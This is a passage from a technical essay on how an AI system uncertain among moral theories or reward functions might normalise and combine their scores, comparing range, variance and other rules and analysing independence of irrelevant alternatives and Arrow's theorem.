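A and D score no higher than B under either theory, and B and C have identical scores, so the choice is between B and E. B scores 1 higher than E under the two-level theory, and E scores 5 higher than B under the outlier theory. The choice therefore depends on how a difference of 1 on the first scale compares with a difference of 5 on the second. The table gives the divisors, the ratio *r* of the two-level difference to the outlier difference after rescaling, and the credence in the two-level theory above which the system chooses B. That credence is 1/(1 + *r*).

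| Rule | *s*, two-level | *s*, outlier | Ratio of steps | Choose B above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Max-mean | 0.4 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Mean-min | 0.6 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| Variance | 0.49 | 3.16 | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.6 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Median deviation | 0.4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under range normalisation, for example, the two-level step stays at 1 and the outlier step becomes 5/10 = 0.5, so breaking the two-level theory's one rule counts twice as much as an ordinary step in the outlier theory. Median deviation makes the two steps equal. With a credence of 0.4 in the two-level theory, the system chooses B under range, max-mean and mean-min, and E under the other three.

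The figures differ because the rules weight extreme scores differently. The outlier theory's range of 10 comes from two options, A and E, and dividing by it shrinks the steps between all the others. The two-level theory has no options in the middle, so its range equals its ordinary step. Variance, mean absolute difference and median deviation depend on how many options lie far from the rest, which narrows the gap between the theories.

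The example needs more than two options because with only two, all the rules lead to the same choice. If two options are a distance *d* apart, *s* is either *d* or *d*/2, depending only on the rule, so every theory has the same gap after normalisation and the agent chooses the option favoured by the theories with more total credence. Gustafsson (2022) points this out for range and variance in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. On the trolley grid, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in all-harm would switch whether the trolley threatened two people or ten, if the scale were set using only the options of switching and not switching.

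### The meaning of max-mean

Max-mean and mean-min treat a theory differently from its mirror image. Suppose one theory scores five options (0, 5, 5, 5, 5), with one terrible option, and another scores them (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), with one excellent option. Max-mean divides the first theory's scores by 1 and the second's by 4, so the same gap of 5 becomes 5 in the first theory and 1.25 in the second. Mean-min does the reverse. The other four rules treat the two theories alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject max-mean and mean-min because they see no reason to count rare disasters differently from rare triumphs.

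In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a reason to accept the asymmetry. The options there are policies. The mean is the reward an agent can expect from a policy picked at random, and the maximum is what it can expect from the best policy. An agent with a single reward function is, in a sense, only trying to get from the mean to the maximum, and max-mean makes the difference between them equal for every candidate. For each candidate, this difference is also the most, in that candidate's own units, that an agent choosing at random would give up to learn that this was its reward function. The minimum has no such role, and Armstrong suspects that a scale that depends on the worst possible outcome leaves an agent open to extortion.

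On this reading the mirror-image theories differ because one is easier to satisfy. A random choice among five options achieves four fifths of what is possible when only one option is terrible, but one fifth when only one is excellent. The asymmetry becomes extreme with more options. If a theory forbids one policy in 1,000 and is indifferent among the rest, its divisor is one thousandth of its gap, so that gap counts 999 times as much as the gap in its mirror image. This weight comes from the rarity of the forbidden policy and would be the same if the theory forbade something trivial, though someone who thinks of the policy as a catastrophe may welcome it.

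The random policy is also an odd baseline, because no sensible agent would follow it. In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano suggested that any rule based on a mean or a variance should calculate it over the policies that are best according to randomly chosen theories, instead of over policies drawn evenly from all available policies.

Armstrong worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and says the work failed in a certain sense, because no rule was better than the others in every way. Armstrong found max-mean the most appealing, although range normalisation did best on the post's list of formal properties, partly because duplicates do not affect it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord came to favour variance normalisation.

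### Equal say, and the case against range

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by the principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They start with cases and then try to define "influence" precisely.

Their main case against range normalisation concerns Sophie, who has a credence of 1% in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives and nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family only by lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad as the whole distance between those two extremes. If her family has four members and each counts as one happy life, saving them covers 4/20,000,000,000 of that distance, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Weighted by credence, lying loses 0.01 and gains about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so range normalisation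 implies that Sophie should not lie. Lying would be the better choice only if her credence in the ban were below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is a strong objection, because the ban gets its weight from outcomes that have nothing to do with Sophie's decision. Variance normalisation may not solve the problem, though. Suppose that the ban forbids half of all options. The standard deviation of its scores is then 0.5, so a lie lowers the normalised score by 2 units, the smallest drop possible under variance normalisation. If *s* is the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores, measured in lives, Sophie should lie only if 0.99 × 4/*s* is greater than 0.01 × 2, which means that *s* must be below 198. Suppose also that nearly all options have about the same utilitarian score, while a few reach the limits of ten billion. Because variance squares the distances, *s* stays below 198 only if those few options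 make up less than about four in 10¹⁶ of the total. Median deviation does not square the distances, so under that rule Sophie should still lie if the extreme options make up as many as nearly two in 100 million.

Variance is more practical than range for a system with a huge number of policies. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that a rule is often usable only if the system can estimate its statistic by sampling, and that some form of variance is probably best for that. Range requires searching for the best and worst policies. But sampling would almost certainly miss extreme options as rare as the ones in Sophie's case, so the system would underestimate the variance when those options mattered.

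### Say as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not rely on cases alone, and offer two formal arguments for variance. The first has three premises:

1. A theory that gives every option the same score has no say, because it never affects the choice.
2. The further a theory's scores are from such a flat set of scores, the more say the theory has.
3. The right measure of "further" is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, with one axis for each option.

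The two-level theory is then the point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) in five-dimensional space, and the flat sets of scores form a line through points such as (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The theory's mean is 0.6, so the nearest point on the line is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance to it is √(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²), or about 1.10. The outlier theory is about 7.07 from its own nearest flat point. With *n* options, the distance is √*n* times the standard deviation. The paper leaves out the √*n*, which makes no difference while the number of options is fixed. Theories are therefore equally far from indifference exactly when they have equal variance.

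The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is right about scaling, since doubling a theory's scores doubles their effect on the weighted average. But distance also includes the scores of options that have no chance of winning. Half of the outlier theory's variance in the example comes from its score for A, which the system would not choose under any of the six rules. Distance from indifference at best measures a theory's influence over many decisions, in some of which A might be a contender.

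The result depends mostly on the third premise, that distance is Euclidean. If we instead measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between a theory's scores and the flat ones, the nearest flat point has the theory's median in every place, and equal distance means equal median deviation. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest flat point lies midway between the best and worst scores, and equal distance means equal range. All three measures raise the absolute differences to a power *p*, add them and take the *p*-th root. The sum of differences has *p* = 1, Euclidean distance has *p* = 2, and the largest difference is the limit as *p* grows without bound. The choice of *p* determines how heavily extreme scores count towards a theory's influence. In the worked example, the ratio rises from 1.00 at *p* = 1 to 1.29 at *p* = 2 and 2.00 in the limit.

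Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend *p* = 2 as the only member of the family whose geometry treats all directions alike. They concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct here and that mathematical taste might lead someone to another measure. Treating all directions alike means that raising one option's score by 1 and lowering another's by 1 must use as much influence as raising two options' scores by about 0.71 and lowering two others' by the same amount. It is hard to see why influence over decisions should work this way. Treating all *options* alike is a much more natural requirement, but all three measures satisfy it.

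A theorem from voting theory does little to support the argument for variance. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) look for a natural distance between two sets of preferences over gambles. They require the distance to treat options symmetrically and shortest paths to preserve agreement, so that if Betty persuades Alice by the shortest route, Alice never abandons a view they shared at the start. They show that, with four or more options, the only smooth geometry of the kind called Riemannian that qualifies is distance along the surface of an ordinary sphere. The restriction to Riemannian geometries rules out the measures behind range and median deviation before either requirement is applied. The theorem also leaves complete indifference out of the space, because no distance to that point is consistent with the way preferences fit together, but the argument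 for variance needs a distance from indifference. Durand and colleagues also stress that their result has no bearing on comparisons between people.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give an axiomatic argument for range normalisation in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They start from weakened versions of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on combining people's preferences, and prove that, for preferences over gambles, the only procedure that satisfies them all is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. Range and variance normalisation therefore both have axiomatic support, and the dispute between them is about which axioms to accept.

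### Say as voting power

The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the probability that one person's vote decides an election if all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Theories have credences rather than one vote each, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the effect of moving a tiny amount of credence to a theory when the system doesn't know how the rest is divided.

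The core of the proof needs only two options. Suppose that a theory scores A above B by *d* on the common scale, and that the other theories, weighted by credence, favour one of the options by an unknown amount. Moving a small credence *p* to the theory shifts the comparison towards A by about *p* × *d*. This changes the choice only if the other theories favoured B by less than that, and for small *p* the probability of this is proportional to *p* × *d*. A theory with twice the gap is therefore twice as likely to change the choice. Averaged over pairs of options, a theory's voting power is proportional to the mean absolute difference between its scores, so equal voting power requires normalising by mean absolute difference.

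Cotton-Barratt and colleagues arrive at variance by weighting each changed decision by how much it matters according to the theory. For utilitarianism, they say, a decision about a pinprick matters far less than a decision about a million deaths. A changed choice between A and B is worth *d* according to the theory, so the expected gain is proportional to *p* × *d* × *d*. The average of *d*² over all pairs, including each option paired with itself, is exactly twice the variance, so equal expected gain requires equal variance. In the example, the outlier theory has an average *d*² of 20 and a variance of 10.

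In the full proof, ignorance means that the rest of the credence is as likely to favour any one option as any other, has some chance of being close to a tie, and varies smoothly there. The proof also requires that whether one option is available does not depend on which others are. The symmetry between options is doubtful for moral theories, because most of them agree that murder is worse than a white lie. If near-ties are rarer for such a pair than for a disputed one, a theory's score for murder can seldom change a decision. The same derivation would then equalise a weighted variance in which contested comparisons count for more. Ignorance is also an artificial assumption for a system that has a fixed list of candidates and has already assigned their credences.

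Weighting by stakes raises a further problem because the gain needs a unit, and normalisation is needed in the first place because the theories lack a common one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the unit to be the one that the rule itself produces. They say this constraint does not sound strong but is enough to single out variance. Other units would give other rules. If each theory's gain were measured as a share of its own range, for instance, equal gain would require dividing its scores by their variance divided by their range, and the ratio in the worked example would be 0.83 instead of 1.29. Without the weighting, the argument relies only on probabilities, which mean the same thing for every theory. For candidates that have no real common unit, this seems a good reason to prefer the unweighted version, and therefore to normalise by mean absolute difference.

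Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance is the best of the six, because it is the only rule that both arguments support and it follows from what they consider the most natural form of each. MacAskill and colleagues are more confident, saying that variance alone gives theories equal say on either way of making that idea precise. The agreement between the two arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because variance results from a premise in each that introduces a square: Euclidean distance in the first and weighting by stakes in the second. Without those premises, the first argument can lead to median deviation or range, and the second leads to mean absolute difference.

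The choice between normalising by variance and by mean absolute difference hardly matters, at least in the example. The two rules give ratios of 1.29 and 1.33, so they lead to different decisions only when the credence in the two-level theory is between about 0.43 and 0.44.

### Why theories should have equal say

Both arguments assume that equal say is worth having. Lockhart defended range normalisation as a principle of fair competition between theories, like counting every qualified voter's vote equally however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues argue that one cannot be unfair to a theory, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way, at least when there is a fact about how theories compare.

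They therefore defend equal influence only for theories that are truly incomparable. If no fact settles how two theories compare, nobody can object that one of them really has higher stakes, and a scale that lets one theory dominate looks biased. This answers the charge of misrepresentation, but it does not show that influence must be exactly equal, or in which of the six senses it should be equal.

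*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) argues, without relying on fairness to theories, that a society is unlikely to accept agents that may completely ignore ethical views in which it has high credence. This is a good reason to avoid a scale on which one theory always wins. It applies best when the credences reflect public opinion, and any scale that gives widely held views substantial influence would satisfy it. Another worry is that a person who is nearly sure of one theory might have to do things that are terrible according to it. Both considerations rule out extreme scales, but neither is a reason to choose a ratio of 1.0 over 2.5, or the reverse.

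### Theories that already share a scale

When the values in different theories are comparable, equalising the theories' statistics can misrepresent them. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans but differ over whether animals count. Under the theory that counts both, a human life is worth twice as much as an animal's.

| Option | Humans only | Humans and animals | Humans and animals, range-normalised |
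|---|---|---|---|
| No humans or animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Normalising by range makes humans worth only a fifth as much under the theory that also counts animals as under the one that counts only humans. Normalising by variance does little better, giving the 100 humans a value of about 22. Yet the two theories seem to measure the value of humans in the same unit, and one just assigns value to animals as well.

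MacAskill and colleagues give four more arguments of this kind, including the following cases. Meursault gradually loses his belief in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. Less seems to matter on each successive view. A statistical rule instead puts whatever he still values on the same scale, so the stakes fall to zero only when he values nothing. Abel is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both have value, but knows how he would trade one for the other if both did. He can reasonably use that exchange rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment, but the rules ignore it. Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment are incomparable, but the rules compare them anyway.

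The remaining argument concerns theories that rank every gamble identically but assign different stakes. Suppose someone who has always valued friends and family more than strangers comes to value everyone equally. She might decide that friends and family matter less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as friends and family always did. Both views recommend the same actions, but on the second, more is at stake in every life. A rule that depends only on the pattern of scores must give both views the same scale. The argument requires only that a person can reasonably distinguish the two views, even if one could argue that they are really a single theory.

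These arguments are convincing reasons not to treat any of the six rules as the truth about how theories compare, but they do not count against using a rule as a convention where no comparison exists. Tarsney's approach, which compares theories through the principles they share, can set the scale within a group of related theories, and a statistical rule can then set the scale between groups.

The order of these steps matters. Ecoffet and Lehman, following earlier work by MacAskill, suggest first averaging comparable theories into one "virtual" theory and then combining it with the rest. MacAskill and colleagues later found a problem with merging theories this way, which a slightly altered version of their example shows. One theory, with a credence of 4/9, gives three options the scores (20, 10, 0). Two other theories share a scale with each other but not with the first. One scores the options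 (20, 10, 0) and has a credence of 2/9, and the other scores them (0, 10, 20) and has a credence of 3/9. Averaging these two produces (8, 10, 12), a slight preference for the third option, because they largely cancel out. Variance normalisation then stretches the merged scores to (0, 10, 20), and the merged theory has a combined credence of 5/9, so the third option wins.

If the credence of 2/9 falls to zero and the other two credences rise in proportion, to 4/7 and 3/7, the first option wins. The system now chooses that option because it lost confidence in a theory that ranks it highest. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend keeping the comparable theories separate and computing one standard deviation from all their scores. In this example, that leaves every score unchanged, and the first option wins both before and after the change in credence.

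## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: several conditions under one name

All six normalisation rules compute a candidate's divisor from a set of options. Adding an option can therefore change the divisor, which can change how the existing options compare. Critics usually call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But economists, psychologists and computer scientists use that name for several different conditions, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

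### Arrow's condition

Arrow introduced the best-known version in 1951, for combining people's preferences. In the form that is now standard, applied to candidate reward functions instead of people, the combined ranking of two options, A and B, may depend only on how each candidate ranks A and B. Changing where a candidate ranks a third option, C, must not affect it.

The Borda count, a voting rule based on positions, breaks this condition. Suppose an option gets two points for coming first in a candidate's ranking, one for second and none for last, and the system weights the points by its credence in each candidate. Its credence is 0.4 in candidate 1 and 0.6 in candidate 2.

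| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A, B, C | B, A, C | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| After | A, C, B | B, A, C | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Neither candidate changes its order of A and B. Moving C above B in candidate 1's ranking is enough to put A ahead.

Arrow himself worded the condition differently, in terms of choices from a menu, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. If two sets of candidates rank the options on the menu in the same way, the rule must choose the same option for both. This excludes information about options outside the menu, but it lets C influence the choice between A and B whenever C is available, so a Borda count over the menu satisfies it. The pairwise version follows only if a single ranking of all possible options also governs the choice from every menu. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting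 Context into Preference Aggregation*, call this extra assumption menu independence. Arrow made it without listing it as a condition, and Peitler and Schlag know of only one earlier paper that points this out, by Sen in 1993.

Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, divides Arrow's condition into three requirements. The ranking of a set of options must depend only on individual tastes ("individualism"), only on the order of people's preferences ("ordinalism"), and not on anything outside the set ("localism"). The division is useful here because a system whose candidate reward functions share a unit can give up ordinalism and keep localism. It can compare A with B using the sizes of their scores, without considering any other options.

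### Consistency across menus

Arrow's condition compares different sets of candidate reward functions while the menu stays the same. Other conditions keep the reward functions fixed and change the menu, including two proposed by Sen. Contraction consistency requires a system that chooses A from {A, B, C} to also choose A from {A, B}. Expansion consistency requires a system that chooses A from both {A, B} and {A, C} to also choose A from {A, B, C}. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which the best compromise between four budget proposals draws on only three of them, so withdrawing the fourth should not change the compromise.

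Arrow may have confused the two kinds of condition, though scholars still disagree about this. He motivated his own condition with an election in which a politician dies after the poll, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead politician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences need to change in this example. Only the menu changes, so the example illustrates contraction consistency better than it illustrates Arrow's own condition.

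Ecoffet and Lehman use the menu version. In their definition, if the agent chooses A rather than B, adding a new action must not lead it to choose B instead. Contraction consistency implies this, because an agent that chose B from the larger menu would also have to choose B from the smaller one.

People sometimes have good reasons to violate contraction consistency. Peitler and Schlag repeat Sen's example of a dinner guest who, out of politeness, leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. The inconsistency disappears if we treat taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes, which a reward function that values politeness can score differently. We can't redescribe the case this way when a new option merely changes a scale, because every candidate reward function still gives A and B the same scores as before.

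### Bargaining, random choice and duplicates

John Nash used a form of contraction consistency in his theory of bargaining. Two agents choose an option together, and a fixed "disagreement point", in effect an extra option that never leaves the menu, determines what each gets if they fail to agree. Nash required that removing other options not change the agreement, provided that the disagreement point stays the same. His solution picks the option with the largest product of gains over that point. If three options offer gains of (3, 3), (1, 6) and (6, 1), the products are 9, 6 and 6, and removing either losing option leaves the first one best. Changing an agent's unit multiplies all three products by the same number, so the choice stays the same. As Armstrong explains in the blog post *No independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the disagreement point makes this possible by giving both agents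 a zero.

The psychologist Duncan Luce's condition applies to systems that choose at random. It requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to be the same on every menu. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) considers voters who choose between Left, Right and Other. If one voter's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing Other must raise the first two to 0.625 and 0.375, so that their ratio stays at 5 to 3. The multinomial logit model, which is common in such studies, always meets this condition because it makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore depends only on their own scores.

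Luce's condition gives implausible results when one option duplicates another. Suppose a voter is equally likely to choose either of two politicians, Left and Right, and a third politician identical to Left enters the race. Under Luce's condition, each of the three has a probability of one third, so the chance of a left-wing vote rises from a half to two thirds, although the voter has no new kind of option.

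Independence of duplicates requires that adding an exact copy of an option not change the choice, except perhaps between the copies. The max-mean rule violates it with only three options. Suppose candidate 1, with a credence of 0.6, scores A at 1 and B at 0, and candidate 2, with a credence of 0.4, does the reverse. With only A and B on the menu, max-mean divides both candidates' scores by 0.5, and A wins by 1.2 to 0.8. Adding a copy of B changes the divisors to 2/3 and 1/3, and B wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Range normalisation satisfies the condition because a copy can't change a candidate's best or worst score. Variance normalisation still picks A in this example, but with one more distinct option, a copy can change its choice too. Independence of duplicates is a weak condition, because a rule can satisfy it and still change its choice when someone adds an option that is not a copy.

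### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

- work for every possible combination of rankings;
- always produce a ranking, with no cycles;
- rank A above B whenever every candidate does;
- avoid having a dictator, a candidate whose strict preferences the rule always follows, whatever the others prefer;
- satisfy the pairwise version of independence.

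Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. If three equally probable candidate reward functions rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, two thirds of the credence favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. Following the most probable candidate satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, because with fixed credences the same candidate always determines the ranking.

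The theorem may not apply to moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Susan Hurley that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining criteria need not handle every combination of rankings. This is right for a system whose candidates and options are fixed. A designer who has to choose a rule before knowing all the candidates or decisions has more use for one that works in general. Other versions of the theorem cover a single set of rankings. Instead of independence, they require the rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the candidates rank both pairs in the same pattern. That requirement is easy to reject, since one pair might involve a pinprick and the other a million deaths.

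### Scores without a common unit

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another under each candidate. Scores include this information, but Sen showed in 1970 that they do not avoid the problem if each candidate's scale is arbitrary.

Suppose one reward function scores A at 10 and B at 9, while another scores A at 10 and B at 1. Multiplying the first function's scores by 9 and subtracting 80 keeps A at 10 and lowers B to 1, without changing the function's preferences. A rule that ignores arbitrary differences of scale, and uses only the scores for A and B, must therefore treat the two functions alike. Since the same kind of rescaling can match any two pairs of scores in the same order, the rule can use only which option scores higher, not how close the scores are, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

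Adding a third option, C, that both functions score at 0 changes this. The gap between A and B is then one tenth of the gap between A and C in one function and nine tenths in the other, and rescaling cannot alter those fractions. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), d'Aspremont and Gevers make the general point that a meaningful comparison of gains requires at least three measurements.

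Building on work by Julian Blau, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that, with four or more options, it makes no difference if we relax Arrow's condition to require only that the ranking of any three options depend on the scores of those three alone. Suppose two sets of scores agree on A and B but on nothing else. We can construct a third set that matches the first on A, B and C, and the second on A, B and D. The third set agrees with each of the others on three options, so the rule must rank A and B the same way in all three sets. The ranking of A and B therefore depends only on the scores for those two, which is Arrow's pairwise condition.

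Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, extended the impossibility to preferences between gambles, confirming a conjecture by the economist Paul Samuelson. They assumed that there are at least four options and that both the individual and the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. They also assumed a form of continuity and said that the result fails without it. Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland (1980), in a comment on the paper, showed that the continuity assumption is unnecessary.

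Brandl and Brandt find one exception for preferences of this kind. A rule that treats all individuals alike can satisfy Arrow's conditions if each individual merely sorts the options into two classes, as a moral theory does if it only permits or forbids them. That rule is approval voting, which favours the option that the most individuals approve of.

Shared grades can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If every candidate rates options on the same scale, such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", a rule that ranks options by their median grade can meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related impossibility result holds when people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade. Two moral theories may likewise have different thresholds for "gravely wrong", so there is still the problem of finding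 a common scale.

### Testing the impossibility claims

Ecoffet and Lehman define IIA as a condition on menus. Arrow's theorem does not show, as they conclude, that any deterministic voting system satisfying this condition and the Pareto condition must be a dictatorship. Suppose a system adds up all-harm and caused-harm with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, treating a point as worth the same in both. An option's total doesn't depend on what else is on the menu, so removing a losing option can't change the choice. The sum also satisfies the Pareto condition, and neither candidate is a dictator.

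Summing avoids Arrow's impossibility result by using the sizes of the scores, which it assumes are comparable. Keeney (1976) showed that five reasonable-looking assumptions about combining a group's numerical utilities lead to a weighted sum, but that setting the weights requires comparisons between people. d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that when utilities share a unit, the plain sum is the only rule that treats individuals alike, satisfies a strong Pareto condition and compares any two options using only their scores. The last of these conditions is independence, which is easy to satisfy given a common unit.

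Armstrong's claim is harder to refute because it is about normalisation, where the candidates have no common unit. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* asserts that if a normalisation satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, it cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives. *No independence of irrelevant alternatives* proves this for rules that treat two agents alike and pick a single option, and the proof applies equally to two candidates with equal credence.

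| Option | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 1, rescaled | Candidate 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 2.6 | 1.2 | removed | removed |
| T | 3 | 0 | removed | removed |

Swapping the two candidates' scores turns P into T and Q into S but leaves R in place, so a rule that treats the candidates alike must pick R. If we remove S and T, contraction consistency requires the rule to keep picking R. But we can halve candidate 1's scores and subtract 2 from candidate 2's without changing either candidate's preferences. The remaining options are then symmetrical around Q, so the rule must pick Q.

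One commenter objected that S and T are not irrelevant, because agents can use them as bargaining chips. That may be a good defence of menu-dependence in a negotiation, but it doesn't apply to a single system that is uncertain about its reward function, because nobody is bargaining.

The proof has a gap that matters more here. Its last step assumes that the scores for S and T cannot affect the choice once those options are gone. Suppose instead that the system sets its scale once, from all five options, and keeps it. Both candidates then have a range of 3, so their scores need no relative adjustment. R has the highest total, 4 against 3.8 for Q, both before and after S and T are removed. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition, has no dictator, needs no common unit and is consistent across menus. It violates only the requirement to ignore the scores of options outside the menu.

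Peitler and Schlag prove that this trade-off is general. No rule can satisfy menu independence and also ignore values outside the menu if it treats individuals alike, satisfies a strong Pareto condition and produces von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. They then weaken each of the two conditions in turn, so that it applies only to an option that each individual finds as good as some gamble between the others, and whose value therefore lies within the others' range. When they weaken menu independence, the only remaining rule scales each individual's utilities from 0 to 1 over the menu and adds them. If they weaken the other condition instead, the only remaining rule does this scaling over all possible options.

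The key step in the proof uses a menu with one option for each individual, which is best for that individual and worst for everyone else. Equal treatment requires the rule to be indifferent between these options, and this makes everyone's gap between best and worst count the same. Both theorems assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* individuals. To represent unequal credences, such as 0.6 and 0.4, we can imagine three individuals with one reward function and two with another.

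A pricing example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A firm with no production costs can either charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. There are equal numbers of students and adults. Consumer surplus is how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay.

| Prices | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Sum in dollars | Sum, scaled over all prices | Sum, scaled over the menu |
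|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Single | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 | 1 |

With the dollar as a common unit, the single price is better. Peitler and Schlag scale each group's surplus from 0, when the price is too high for anyone to buy, to 1, when the good is free, and on that scale separate prices are better. A scale based only on the two policies gives each group's preferred policy a 1 and the other a 0, so the policies tie. Peitler and Schlag's result depends on a free supply being worth $40,000 to students. If it were worth more than $98,000, and the surplus under both policies stayed the same, the single price would be better. A price that nobody proposes to charge can therefore decide between the two policies, which violates Arrow's condition.

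The next table compares seven rules, all of which rank A above B whenever every candidate does. "Pairwise" means that the rule compares A and B using only their scores. Arrow's condition is stricter because it lets the rule use only how each candidate ranks A and B, and a weighted sum would fail it.

| Rule | No dictator | Needs no common unit | Pairwise | Ignores options off the menu | Consistent across menus | Ignores duplicates |
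|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with fixed weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range over all possible options | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance over all possible options | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Range over the menu | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variance over the menu | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Follow the most probable candidate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
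| Credence-weighted majority | Only if no credence exceeds 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can cycle | Yes |

Armstrong's claim is therefore correct if IIA means the pairwise condition, but incorrect if it means consistency across menus. A scale computed from the menu violates both conditions, because C affects the comparison of A and B while it is available and stops affecting it once it is removed. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Arrow's theorem may make it impossible to remove their variance-based rule's sensitivity to added actions. In their sense of IIA, it can be removed by computing the variance once over every action the agent might ever have. The agent's choices would then depend on actions it cannot take.

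### Third options as evidence of strength

When candidates have no common unit, there is a good case for giving up Arrow's condition. Dhillon and Mertens start from the argument that we can say someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D only by also comparing these options with others. If so, a rule that accounts for strength of preference must violate the condition. The doctor's scale for treating a skin complaint, for example, needed death or some other third outcome to show how much worse a partial cure was than a complete one.

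An example by the economist David Pearce, which Peitler and Schlag retell, makes the condition look unreasonable. Four of five children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth child prefers y because it cures their fatal illness. To show how much stronger the fifth child's preference is, Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other children dies instead. If each child's scale runs from 0 for death to 1 for the best outcome, and the extra toy is worth 0.001, then x totals 4 and y nearly 5. Arrow's condition forbids using the added options, which leaves only a vote of four to one for x. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing the condition on ethical methods of combining preferences an unfortunate idea, and blames logical positivism's influence on economics.

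The same thing can happen with moral theories. A system might have a credence of 0.8 in theories on which x is slightly better, and 0.2 in one on which x is catastrophic. It should not have to choose x just because the first group has more credence.

Arrow later defended the condition on the grounds that nobody can observe preferences between unavailable options. This argument is weak for a reward function that someone has written down, because the system can compute its score for any option. It is stronger for a learned reward function, whose scores for outcomes far from the training data may be badly wrong. Under range normalisation, a single wrong score for the worst outcome changes the weight that function gets in every comparison.

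A more basic objection is that third options measure strength only within a candidate. They can show that all-harm's gap between A and B is one tenth of its gap between A and C, but not how the larger gap compares with anything in caused-harm. Equating the two candidates' ranges assumes an answer. The toy example seems convincing partly because we already believe that death is about equally bad for each child. We have no similar belief about the worst outcomes according to two moral theories. If candidates already share a unit, as two forms of utilitarianism may when they agree about people, their scores already show strength, and the argument against Arrow's condition doesn't apply.

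It also matters who selects the third options. Peitler and Schlag criticise a related theory for leaving the set of relevant outcomes open, because a planner could then justify nearly any decision by handpicking the set. Their own rule uses all possible options, which makes it less exposed to this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as possible. That decision hardly matters in the pricing example. Even if we count subsidised prices as possible, with the same straight-line demand, separate prices remain better until the subsidy exceeds about $214 per unit. But moral theories often lack a natural limit like the one prices have near zero. In Sophie's case, the limit of ten billion lives of agony determined whether she could lie to a murderer.

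## How adding an option changes the choice between the others

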